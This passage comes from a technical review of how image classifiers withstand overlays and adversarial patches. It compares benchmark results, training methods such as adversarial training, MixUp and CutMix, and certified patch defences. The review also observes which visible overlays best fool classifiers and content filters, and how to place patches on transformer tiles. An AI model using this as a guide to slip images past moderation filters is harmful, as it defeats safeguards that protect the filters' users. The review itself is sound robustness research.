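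Giving every group equal weight makes the score noisier, because one picture of an airliner then counts as much as 109 pictures of dogs. For a model that is right on 70% of the pictures in every group, the standard error rises from about 0.45 to 1.0 percentage points. The 10,350 pictures then give a score only as precise as about 2,000 pictures spread evenly over the groups would.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LAION-C* by using the same number of pictures (273) for each of their own 16 groups. They chose the number of pictures so that a 3-point difference between two models would be statistically significant. They also removed by hand any picture that showed objects from more than one group. Their benchmark has six perturbations, including stickers and overlapping geometric shapes, each at five strengths.

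### Requiring the right answer under every perturbation

Joint accuracy, the share of pictures that a model gets right under all the perturbations, depends on how much its failures overlap as well as on its accuracy under each perturbation. Suppose a model's accuracies under three perturbations are 80%, 70% and 65%, so it fails on 20%, 30% and 35% of the pictures. If it never fails twice on the same picture, it fails at least once on 85% of them, and the joint accuracy is 15%. If the smaller sets of failures all fall within the largest, it fails at least once on only 35%, and the joint accuracy is 65%. If the failures are independent, the joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 36%.

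In general, for n perturbations with accuracies a₁ to aₙ, the joint accuracy J lies in the range

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - (n-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

Some pictures are hard under any perturbation, so J will probably be higher than it would be under independence. Checking this requires recording the answers for each picture.

Kaufmann and colleagues instead average the accuracies over the eight perturbations of ImageNet-UA. In the example above, the average is 72% whether the joint accuracy is 15% or 65%. An average is suitable when each picture undergoes one perturbation chosen at random, and joint accuracy when someone can try them all. A large ConvNeXt-V2 model averages 19.2% on ImageNet-UA but scores 0.0% on the perturbation that alters the picture's JPEG compression, so its joint accuracy would also be 0.0%.

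Adding a perturbation to the set can lower joint accuracy but never raise it, so joint scores are comparable only if they cover the same perturbations. Stimberg's team draws parameters only once per perturbation, so its score does not cover someone who keeps redrawing the same kind of overlay. Worst-of-k accuracy covers those repeated draws.

### Estimating the highest attainable score

Some perturbed pictures are unrecognisable, so even a perfect model would not score 100%. To estimate the highest achievable score, Stimberg and colleagues combined models in increasingly generous ways. They first used the best model for each perturbation. This was a CLIP model for the perturbation that places the picture on a screen or window, and a vision transformer called ViT-B8 for the other two. They then counted a picture as correctly classified if at least one model in a set classified it correctly.

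The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that at least one model would be right about an unrecognisable picture if each model guessed independently among the 16 groups.

| Combination | Joint accuracy | At least one lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for each perturbation | 69.8% | 6% |
| Either of these two models | 80.4% | 12% |
| Any of the best models from five families | 86.9% | 28% |
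| Any of all 38 models | 95.1% | 91% |

The 95.1% is weak evidence, because with 38 models, at least one is very likely to guess correctly by chance. Suppose half of the pictures had one version that nobody could recognise. At least one of the 38 models would still guess correctly for 91% of these, so the joint accuracy could be almost 96%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so lucky guesses are rarer than this. But Stimberg's team concedes that the figure may be too extreme, since adding enough random models would bring the score arbitrarily close to 100%.

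Luck contributes much less to the 80.4% score. The team concludes that scores over 80% are realistic, compared with about 62% for ViT-B8, the best single model. A better model could exceed 80.4%, because it might recognise pictures that both of these models miss.

The team's visual check gives another rough estimate of the highest attainable score. The check allowed up to 2 unrecognisable pictures in 50, or 4%, for each perturbation. If all three perturbations reached this limit, between 4% and 12% of the pictures would have at least one unrecognisable version, depending on how much the failures overlapped. The highest attainable score would then be between 88% and 96%.

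### Checking the pictures with people

Kaufmann and colleagues used the majority answer of four raters in their multiple-choice test of the ImageNet-UA pictures. The raters could choose a label or mark a picture as corrupted. On average, they labelled about 91% of the perturbed pictures correctly.

The raters scored lowest on Glitch, mostly because they marked pictures instead of labeling them. They gave a wrong label to only 3.8% of the Glitch pictures. On Elastic, which warps the picture, they scored 92.0% but gave a wrong label to 6.0%. The raters also marked 4.2% of the clean pictures, a higher share than for six of the eight perturbations, so the marks don't measure damage alone.

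People had an easier task than the models, because the instructions told them that one of the listed labels was right, while the models had to choose among 1,000 classes. The check is good evidence that people can still recognise most of the pictures, but part of the gap between their 91% and an ordinary ResNet-50's 1.6% comes from the easier task.

Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same 16 choices. Nineteen students labelled 11,400 pictures in a dark room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on the icon for their choice, and earned a bonus for good results. The best models matched or beat the best of these people.

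If a model can recognise pictures that people cannot, human accuracy is not the upper limit on its score. A human check is still necessary when testing whether a disguised picture gets past a filter while viewers can still recognise its content. For that check, 2.5 seconds may be too short, because people online can look at a picture for as long as they like.

### Accuracy and attack success rate

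Accuracy under perturbation counts all pictures, whereas the attack success rate counts only those that the model gets right when clean. Let C be the clean accuracy, R the accuracy under perturbation, and B the share of pictures that the model gets right both times. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{B}{C} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

Published tables often give C and R but not B. The right-hand side is then the lowest possible success rate. It is usually a good estimate of the actual rate, because a perturbation rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one.

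The two measures can rank models differently, as in these results from Pintor and colleagues for their ready-made patches. The ResNet-50 here is not the adversarially trained one discussed earlier.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Lowest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 41% |
| Another adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 53.5% | 38.5% | 28% |

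Inception v3 gets more pictures right with the patch than the ResNet-50 does, but the patch's success rate is higher against Inception v3 because it makes that model get wrong a larger share of the pictures it got right without the patch. The missing values of B are unlikely to reverse this, because the patch would have to correct the ResNet-50's answer on at least one in seven of the pictures it got wrong when clean.

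Accuracy with the patch is the better measure for choosing a model to use, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not a patch caused it. The success rate is more useful for studying the patch's effect on a model, but it should be reported with the clean accuracy. A model that recognises only the easiest pictures may have a low success rate simply because a patch is less likely to cause errors on easy pictures.

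A tester can also compare models using only the pictures that all of them classify correctly when clean. All the models are then tested on the same pictures, and none starts with an advantage. But adding more models removes more of the difficult pictures, so the remaining set becomes easier and less typical.

### Controls of equal area and position

Low accuracy on pictures with an adversarial patch does not show why the patch works. To find out, a tester can paste five different squares of the same size at the same positions on the same pictures and compare the model's accuracy with each square.

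| Square | What the drop from the previous accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Blank, in a neutral colour | Hiding part of the picture |
| Random noise | Adding strong colours and edges |
| Natural photograph | Adding a real object or texture |
| Patch optimised on another model | Optimising the pixels without access to this model |
| Patch optimised on this model | Having access to this model |

For the first square, the drop is measured from the accuracy on the clean pictures. Some drops may be negative, since noise may do more harm than a photograph. Shuffling the optimised patch's pixels is a convenient way to make the noise, because it keeps the colours and destroys only the pattern.

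The number of attempts has to be equal too. A tester who picks the best of ten patches should also pick the best of ten photographs, and should make both choices using pictures outside the test. Both patches should be optimised with the same program for the same number of steps, or the last drop will partly reflect better optimisation.

None of the patch experiments described so far used all five squares. Pintor and colleagues tested random patches and patches from other models. Brown's team used a photograph of a toaster, but no blank or noise square. Similar controls work for overlays, such as the scrambled words used to control for the meaning of text.

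Kaufmann and colleagues report results for three versions of Glitch on a small ConvNeXt-V2 model. The model's accuracy was 82.1% on clean pictures, 69.7% when Glitch used random parameters, 56.4% when the parameters were optimised on a vision transformer and 7.4% when they were optimised on the model itself. Random parameters lowered accuracy by 12 points, optimising them on another model lowered it by 13 more, and optimising them on the model itself lowered it by a further 49. A test that used only overlays transferred from another model would miss most of the accuracy loss that an attacker with the weights could cause.

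### Comparing corrupted and adversarial tiles

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared ordinary damage with optimised patches on DeiT, a vision transformer, and ResNets of similar accuracy. DeiT-small classifies 79.9% of clean pictures correctly and ResNet-50 78.8%, while DeiT-tiny gets 72.2% and ResNet-18 69.4%. They trained the ResNets with exactly the same settings as the transformers.

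Training settings can affect robustness without affecting clean accuracy. In a trial on the very small CIFAR-10 pictures, two versions of ResNet-18 were both about 94% accurate. A patch fooled the version with weight standardisation on 51% of pictures, and the version with both weight standardisation and group normalisation on 71%. A difference in robustness between two published models may therefore have nothing to do with whether they are transformers.

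In the main experiment, the researchers damaged some of the 196 tiles in each picture with 15 common corruptions, such as noise and blur, at full strength. Separately, they replaced one to four tiles with adversarial patches. They used the LaVAN method to optimise each patch for one picture and position. The table gives each model's error rate on the pictures that both models in the pair classified correctly when clean.

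| Perturbed tiles | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

The transformers withstand corrupted tiles better than the ResNets but are more vulnerable to adversarial ones. A test with only one kind of tile would therefore miss one of these differences. The comparison is good evidence about the models because the two models in each pair had the same training and are tested on the same pictures.

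The two kinds of tile are less well matched for comparison because they cover different areas. One tile covers 0.5% of the picture, so the adversarial patches cover at most 2%, while the corrupted tiles in the table cover at least 16%. The contrast is even greater at equal area, because Gu and colleagues found that four corrupted tiles hardly reduced accuracy in either kind of model. The transformers' advantage on corrupted tiles therefore appears only over areas where adversarial patches would fool every model almost every time. *Patch-Fool* (2022) likewise reports that the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks seems to depend on how densely and how strongly the perturbation changes each tile.

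When tested on a model other than the one it was made for, a one-tile patch fooled that model on at most 2.2% of pictures. Nearly all of the effect of such a small patch therefore comes from optimising it on the model under test.

### Aligning a patch with the tiles

The adversarial patches exactly covered whole tiles, giving the attacker full control of those tiles in the transformer. A ResNet doesn't divide the image into tiles, so a patch in the same pixel position doesn't give the attacker equivalent control over both models.

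Gu and colleagues moved finished patches without optimising them again. On DeiT-tiny, a patch shifted sideways or down by one pixel fooled the model on only about 2% of pictures, but one shifted by 16 pixels, which put it exactly over another tile, still fooled it on almost 30%. On the ResNets, the moved patches succeeded less than 1% of the time at any distance. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes the need to align patches precisely with the tiles as a serious obstacle to using them in practice.

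They then optimised patches at random positions, where a patch could straddle several tiles. The success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, so alignment with the tiles explains part of its vulnerability. They report that the transformers were still more vulnerable than the ResNets.

Patch position also affects the comparison. Patches near the centre fool the ResNets more often than patches in the corners, but position makes little difference to the transformers. The ResNets were also weakest at the centre on pictures whose objects lay in the corners, so the effect is not simply due to most objects being in the middle of the picture. A test that used only the corners would exaggerate the ResNets' advantage.

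The researchers attribute the transformers' weakness to attention, the mechanism that decides how much each tile contributes to the next layer. Attention uses softmax, so a tile with a much higher score than the others can get nearly all the weight. If one tile scores 8 points more than each of 196 equal competitors, it gets 94% of the weight. Dividing all the scores by 2 before the softmax lowers this to 22%. When the researchers smoothed attention in this way, the patches fooled the transformers less often, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. One adversarial tile fooled an MLP-Mixer, a network that also cuts the picture into tiles but has no attention, on 31% of pictures, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Both results support the explanation, although the Mixer differs from a transformer in other ways too.

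## Which models withstand overlays, and what training changes

In 2023, Stimberg and colleagues ran their benchmark on 38 pretrained models, none of which had been trained on the perturbations. (Their abstract gives the number as 33, probably because it leaves out the five CLIP models.) They also trained their own models to find out which methods make a classifier more robust.

### Results by model family

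The table shows the best model from each of five families. The last column gives the joint accuracy, which is the share of pictures the model classifies correctly under all three held-out perturbations.

| Model | Clean | ColorPatternOverlay | LowContrastTriangles | PerspectiveComposition | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 22.6% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Big Transfer, ResNet-152x4 | 97.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
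| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 98.8% | 82.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 53.4% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 61.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 55.5% |

The first four models are within about two points of each other on clean pictures, because 16 broad groups are easy to tell apart. Their joint accuracies, however, range from 8% to 62%. The other nine Inception and ResNet models score between 3.7% and 6.5%.

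ViT-B8 has the best joint accuracy, but ConvNeXt-XLarge beats it on ten of the 22 perturbations (Stimberg and colleagues write eight). Its largest leads are 8.7 points when the picture is shrunk and placed on a photograph, and 8.0 points when the picture has a border of random pixels. ConvNeXt could therefore have ranked first with a different set of three held-out perturbations.

Larger models generally do better than smaller ones of the same family, but size helps little against some overlays. All ten Inception and ResNet models score between 54.8% and 59.1% when a photograph is blended over the picture. ViT-B8 also outperforms ViT-L16 despite having far fewer weights. ViT-B8 divides each picture into 784 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, whereas ViT-L16 uses 196 larger tiles. Smaller tiles may help because more of them fit entirely between the lines or icons of an overlay, but nobody has tested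 this explanation here.

The effect of pretraining data is clearest in the Big Transfer models, where one version was trained only on the standard ImageNet images and another was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The extra data improved accuracy on every perturbation. It helped ConvNeXt-Base on some perturbations, but not on icons, interleaved photographs or two of the three held-out perturbations. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help mainly when a model is still weak.

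They also suggest that training on ImageNet-21K may explain why ConvNeXt models and vision transformers do better than older designs, and write that all of these models were trained on it. But four of the seven ConvNeXt models they tested were not. Comparing those four with Big Transfer models that also lacked the extra data would better isolate the effect of the design.

Joint accuracy is clearly correlated with accuracy on the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet test, so this clean accuracy is a reasonable first guide for choosing a pretrained model. The correlation doesn't show that raising clean accuracy makes a model robust, because the models with the best clean accuracy also tend to be larger, newer and trained on more data.

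These scores are from 2023 and do not cover image networks released since. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that commercial image-moderation services remain sensitive to simple changes to a picture.

### Errors that favour one class

Some perturbations cause a classifier to give many different pictures the same wrong label. Stimberg and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 often misclassified pictures as "clock" after PerspectiveTransform, which distorts the picture and fills the rest of the frame with black. They think the result may look like a clock on a wall. The model often misclassified pictures as "elephant" after Texturize, which repaints the picture in the style of a texture photograph, probably because some of the textures are grey and resemble elephant skin.

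The team chose added photographs that showed no object from the 16 groups. This precaution did not prevent the elephant errors, because a texture can suggest a class without showing any object. A tester can find such cases by counting how often the model gives each wrong answer. If one answer dominates, the tester can replace the texture or background to see whether it caused the errors.

### CLIP on embedded pictures, patterns and text

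CLIP ViT-L14 is the best of the five models on PerspectiveComposition, which puts the picture on a phone screen or in a window. It scores 82.2%, 6 points below its clean accuracy, whereas ViT-B8 loses 28 points. On the other two held-out perturbations, CLIP is behind ViT-B8, by 10 points on the coloured patterns and 19 on the low-contrast triangles.

Of the 22 perturbations, TextOverlay lowers CLIP's accuracy the most, from 88.0% to 65.7%. It lowers ViT-B8's accuracy only from 99.1% to 96.2%. Icons lower CLIP's accuracy by just 12 points, but they reduce ViT-B8's accuracy more than text does. These results fit the explanation that the words themselves mislead CLIP, but the comparison doesn't include the scrambled text needed to confirm it.

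CLIP's scores also depend unusually strongly on how the tester weights the groups. Its joint accuracy is 55.5% when every group counts equally but 28.8% when every picture does. Stimberg and colleagues suspect that CLIP does badly on one of the largest groups. That group is probably dogs, which make up just over half of the pictures. If CLIP did equally well on the other 15 groups, both scores would be possible only if it got about 2% of the dogs right. Poor results on birds, the second-largest group, could not explain the drop, because even if CLIP got no birds right and did equally well on all the other groups, its accuracy with every picture counted equally would still be about 45%.

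CLIP may recognise more of these dogs than its score shows. The scoring program averages the confidence within each group, which can turn a fairly confident "dog" into another answer. CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels and may spread more of its confidence over unrelated classes than the other models do. One way to check would be to add up the confidences instead of averaging them. The scoring might also help explain why CLIP does slightly better on shrunken pictures with adversarial patches (90.7%) than on clean ones (88.0%).

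The ranking of the models changes again if the right group only has to be among a model's top five guesses. CLIP then ranks first, with a joint accuracy of 87.6%. However, five of the 16 groups picked at random would include the right one 31% of the time on any single picture. A filter that acted on all five guesses would also block many harmless pictures.

### Transferred patches and plain overlays on the same models

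The benchmark includes three ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues, allowing a rough comparison between patches optimised on other models and overlays that someone simply drew. The table gives accuracies, so lower numbers mean a more effective perturbation.

| Model | Patches | Icons | Interleaved photograph | Text | Blended photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V1 | 9.3% | 16.9% | 20.5% | 32.7% | 58.3% |
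| Inception V3 | 80.3% | 16.5% | 25.1% | 38.6% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 (version 1) | 65.6% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 40.4% | 55.9% |
| Average of ten Inception and ResNet models | 59.4% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 41.2% | 57.5% |
| Big Transfer, ResNet-152x4 | 89.8% | 58.9% | 57.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 84.2% | 74.6% | 79.8% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| ViT-B8 | 97.3% | 88.2% | 81.5% | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 90.7% | 76.2% | 72.7% | 65.7% | 80.1% |

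Icons harmed every model in the table more than the patches did, except Inception V1. For the best models of four families, the patches were the mildest of the 22 perturbations. ConvNeXt-XLarge was the exception, since text and blended photographs affected it less than the patches did.

Inception V1's low accuracy with the patches is hard to explain. It is close to the 6% that random guessing would give, while Inception V3 scores 80%. Pintor and colleagues tested the same design, also called GoogLeNet, and it still classified 47% of pictures correctly with a patch, even though it had to choose among 1,000 classes. The benchmark differs from their test because it uses only three of the ten patches, shrinks the picture and places patches in its corners. A tester who used only Inception V1 would conclude that transferred patches are more damaging than any of these overlays, although the results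 for nearly all the other models suggest the opposite.

The comparison does not match icon grids and patches for area, since a grid spans the whole picture while the patches sit in the corners. Some of the errors attributed to the patches may also come from shrinking the picture, and there is no control with plain squares. Still, someone without access to a model would probably fool it more often with an icon grid than with an existing patch. An attacker with the weights could make a much stronger patch.

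### Training on mixed pictures

Stimberg and colleagues compared seven data augmentation methods, which alter the training pictures, on ResNet-50s that were not trained on the benchmark's perturbations. All seven raised the joint accuracy, but it stayed below 10% for every method. Only MixUp and CutMix improved results on all three held-out perturbations, and MixUp helped most overall.

MixUp blends two training pictures, x₁ and x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

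$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label y is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for all others. If λ is 0.7 and the pictures show a dog and a desk, the model should give "dog" 70% confidence and "desk" 30%. The model therefore learns to recognize both overlaid objects, even when one is faint.

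CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a dog's head fills a 112 by 112 pixel rectangle in a 224 by 224 pixel picture of a desk, the label is 25% "dog" and 75% "desk".

MixUp improved accuracy significantly on 15 of the 19 training perturbations and was the best of the seven methods against icons, blended photographs and text. CutMix was best against inverted strips and when the picture was embedded in a photograph or in a blurred copy of itself.

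Some of these strengths match how the methods train. MixUp blends one photograph over another, as the photograph overlay does, and CutMix places a rectangle of one picture in unrelated surroundings, as the embedded-picture test does. Mintun and colleagues warned that such similarities can make a training method look more generally useful than it is. But similarity doesn't explain every result. MixUp also helped against TextOverlay, whose letters are apparently solid, although MixUp never draws solid shapes. It also helped against the low-contrast triangles, which add no second picture.

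AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, helped considerably against the low-contrast triangles but not when the picture was embedded in a scene. A training method that works well on ordinary corruptions therefore may not help against overlays.

### Training on the perturbations themselves

Stimberg and colleagues also trained ResNets on all 19 training perturbations. Half of the training images were clean, and the rest were split equally among the perturbations, with about 2.6% of the total for each. The first column below shows a pretrained ResNet-50 for comparison. Its training settings were different, so small differences between the columns mean little.

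| Test pictures | Ready-trained ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, 19 perturbations | ResNet-200, 19 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.1% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Icons | 19.7% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| Text | 40.4% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Average of the 19 | 43.5% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| ColorPatternOverlay (held out) | 34.9% | 36.1% | 48.4% |
| LowContrastTriangles (held out) | 15.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| PerspectiveComposition (held out) | 34.8% | 34.7% | 37.9% |
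| All three held-out perturbations | 4.9% | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Training roughly doubled average accuracy on the 19 perturbations but hardly changed joint accuracy on the three held-out ones. Even the ResNet-200 remained far less accurate than the best Big Transfer, ConvNeXt and vision transformer models, which had not been trained on any of the perturbations. Someone who tested the trained ResNet-50 only on overlays it was trained on would greatly overestimate how well it handles new ones.

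The results make sense if the models learned to cope with particular kinds of change rather than with visual clutter in general. In tests that left one perturbation out of the training set at a time, ResNets trained on the other 18 learned almost nothing about handling icons. But when 2.6% of the training pictures had icons, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 88% of pictures with icons.

Training on one perturbation sometimes helped with another. Models trained on interleaved photographs did much better on inverted and shifted strips, and those trained on rotated pictures did better on swirled ones. Training on pictures embedded in photographs raised accuracy on the version with a blurred background by over 30%, while the reverse gave a gain of less than 10%. Perhaps a model learns little about ignoring unrelated objects from a blurred copy of the same scene.

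Accuracy on the held-out perturbations depended more on which perturbations were used in training than on how many. Shifted strips, text, halftoning and repainting each helped considerably against the coloured patterns. When the team added the 19 perturbations to the training set one by one, accuracy on the held-out three jumped with certain additions and changed little with the others.

The team then tried four methods designed for test data that differ from the training data:

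- Invariant Risk Minimization looks for features from which the same final decision rule works under every training perturbation.
- DeepCORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal activity similar across perturbations.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the perturbation from that activity, and trains the main network to prevent it from succeeding.
- Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains another that gives more weight to the pictures the first one got wrong.

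None of the methods improved accuracy significantly over ordinary training on the same pictures. The first three use information about which perturbation each training picture carries. They can make a model treat the 19 known perturbations alike, but they don't ensure that it will treat a new one the same way.

The team's own vision transformer, a ViT-B16, did much better. It scored over 90% on each of the training perturbations after training on them, so at least nine in ten of those pictures must still contain enough information to classify them. It also did well on the held-out perturbations when trained without any overlays, and adding overlays to its training helped significantly only with the coloured patterns and low-contrast triangles. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's design, because the transformer's training included MixUp, CutMix and a third method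 that applies random image edits, while these ResNets were trained with only random crops and colour changes.

Some of the ResNet experiments also can't be compared with each other, because they used two training programs with different optimisers. ResNet-50s trained with one program scored about 60% on PerspectiveComposition, while the ResNet-50 trained on all 19 perturbations with the other program scored 35%. That difference is larger than many of the effects the experiments were meant to measure. Comparing MixUp with training on overlays would require running both in the same program.

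### Adversarial training on fixed and optimised overlays

Adversarial training seems to have opposite effects on the two benchmarks. Stimberg and colleagues found that it made ResNet-50s less robust to their held-out perturbations. On the optimised perturbations of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues found large improvements for the same design:

| Limit on the changes in training | Clean accuracy | Average on ImageNet-UA |
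|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| L∞, 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| L2, 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2, 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

The type and strength of the training limit do not explain the conflict. Stimberg's team used an L∞ limit of 4/255, and training with the same limit raised the average on ImageNet-UA from 1.6% to 7.9%.

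A better explanation is that ImageNet-UA optimises its perturbations against the model under test. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the same eight perturbations with random parameters:

| Training | Clean | Random parameters | Optimised parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L2, 5 | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The L2-trained model is 12 points worse than the standard one with random parameters and 12 points better with optimised ones. The kinds of perturbation and the scoring are the same in both tests. So adversarial training can look harmful or helpful on a single set of perturbations, depending on whether someone has optimised them. (Optimised perturbations are usually also stronger than random ones, which may add to the difference.)

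Much of the L2-trained model's 12-point deficit comes from its lower clean accuracy. It starts 20 points below the standard model, but the random perturbations lower its accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 21 for the standard model. Three of the eight random perturbations barely change the image, so the results on these mostly reflect the difference in clean accuracy.

Lower clean accuracy is a weaker explanation for the results of Stimberg and colleagues. They tested whether models identify broad groups such as "dog", so some of the mistakes that adversarial training causes, such as confusing two breeds of terrier, would not count.

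Low contrast may matter more. With a limit of 4/255, an attacker can erase any edge up to eight steps high by darkening its brighter side by four steps and brightening its darker side by four. Adversarial training therefore teaches a model not to rely on such faint edges. LowContrastTriangles can reduce an edge of 40 steps to 8, and ColorPatternOverlay can reduce it further, so the only edges left may be ones the model has learned to ignore. This would not explain a lower score on PerspectiveComposition, which mostly keeps the picture's contrast. One could test the idea by gradually lowering the contrast of clean pictures and comparing models trained with different limits.

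The harm also does not extend to every perturbation. For models trained on clean pictures, Stimberg and colleagues report that adversarial training significantly improved accuracy on seven of the 19 training perturbations, including icons, text and interleaved photographs. The apparent conflict therefore results partly from which three perturbations the team held out. Adversarial training can help even against overlays made without the model, but it is not a dependable defence against new ones.

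### Where the gain on ImageNet-UA comes from

The results behind the 13.9% average differ widely between the eight perturbations. The table shows four ResNet-50s, including one trained with CutMix instead of adversarial training.

| Optimised perturbation | Standard | CutMix | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
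| Glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average | 1.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

JPEG, which changes a picture's compressed data, accounts for about 40% of the gain from L2 training. The L2-trained model has a higher average than the L∞-trained one only because of JPEG. Without it, the L2-trained model averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but these figures don't support that choice for someone mainly concerned with overlays.

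Adversarial training helps against the rings of Wood and the flakes of Snow, but neither kind helps much against the striped noise of Gabor or the polygons of Kaleidoscope, which look most like drawn patterns. CutMix gives a smaller average gain, but it raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points, while adversarial training lowers it by 20. CutMix would be the better choice for a classifier used mostly on ordinary pictures, though neither method makes a ResNet-50 reliable against optimised overlays.

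### Newer models and combined methods on ImageNet-UA

Better models can also gain robustness without adversarial training. The best result on ImageNet-UA came from a large version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. It averaged 27.7% accuracy under attack and scored 86.1% on clean images. A smaller vision transformer with adversarial training averaged 25.8% under attack but scored only 76.8% on clean images.

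DINOv2 and the adversarially trained transformer do well on different perturbations. DINOv2 correctly classified 46.2% of the pictures with Kaleidoscope's optimised polygons, compared with 8.1% for the transformer. The transformer did better on the rings of Wood, with 47.2% to DINOv2's 39.7%, and on JPEG, with 52.6% to 14.3%.

DINOv2's lead may partly reflect a weak attack. Under invisible changes of up to 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% against the benchmark's gradient method but 0.0% against a stronger combination of attacks. The stronger combination lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The gradient method evidently misses many of DINOv2's failures. If it also misses them for overlays, a stronger attack could put DINOv2 behind the adversarially trained models. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test the stronger combination on the eight visible perturbations.

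Comparisons within the ConvNeXt family give clearer evidence of progress. The second version of ConvNeXt adds training without labels and a new normalisation layer. Across three matching model sizes, average accuracy on ImageNet-UA rose from 5.1% to 9.8% for the smallest, from 9.7% to 14.9% for the middle one and from 10.6% to 19.1% for the largest. Clean accuracy also rose by about one point at each size. Because the two changes were introduced together, it is unclear from this comparison which one helped.

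Adversarial training also works better when combined with some kinds of data augmentation, such as PixMix, which mixes training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. On CIFAR-10's very small pictures, adding PixMix to L∞ adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 raised average accuracy on a matching set of eight optimised perturbations from 37.3% to 45.1%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix without adversarial training averaged only 15.0% on the perturbations, though on a smaller network.

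Another method, Meta Noise Generation, learns which noise to add during training so that the model withstands several kinds of small change. It averaged 51.1% on the same CIFAR-10 test, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training in that experiment. Kaufmann and colleagues left testing it on full-size ImageNet pictures to future work, so it is unclear whether the method would help as much there.

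## Defences against patches, and why they do not cover overlays

Training can make a classifier more robust on average, but it guarantees nothing about any particular picture. Some defences against adversarial patches do provide a proven guarantee. They assume that the attacker controls one small region and that every pixel outside it is unaltered. The attacker may choose where the region lies, paint anything inside it, and know exactly how the defence works.

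De-randomized smoothing, an early defence, classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and picks the most common answer. Suppose the strips are 20 pixels wide and one starts at each of the image's 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide then touches 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips. Switching one strip from the right class to a wrong one cuts the right class's lead by two votes, so the right answer is safe if it leads by more than 102 votes.

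The weakness of this approach is that a narrow strip shows too little of the object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that de-randomized smoothing classified only 44.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. For a patch covering 2% of the picture, its certified accuracy was 14.0%, meaning that it provably gave the right answer for that share of pictures, whatever the patch contained and wherever it lay.

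### Covering every possible patch

PatchCleanser shows the model almost the whole picture, blanking out one rectangle at a time. Xiang and colleagues call these rectangles masks. The defender must assume a maximum size for the patch and arrange the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

If the patch is at most p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks need a width of

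$$m = p + s - 1$$

Neighbouring masks then overlap by p − 1 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask by one pixel lies fully inside the next. A patch larger than the defender assumed may not fit under any mask, so the guarantee no longer holds.

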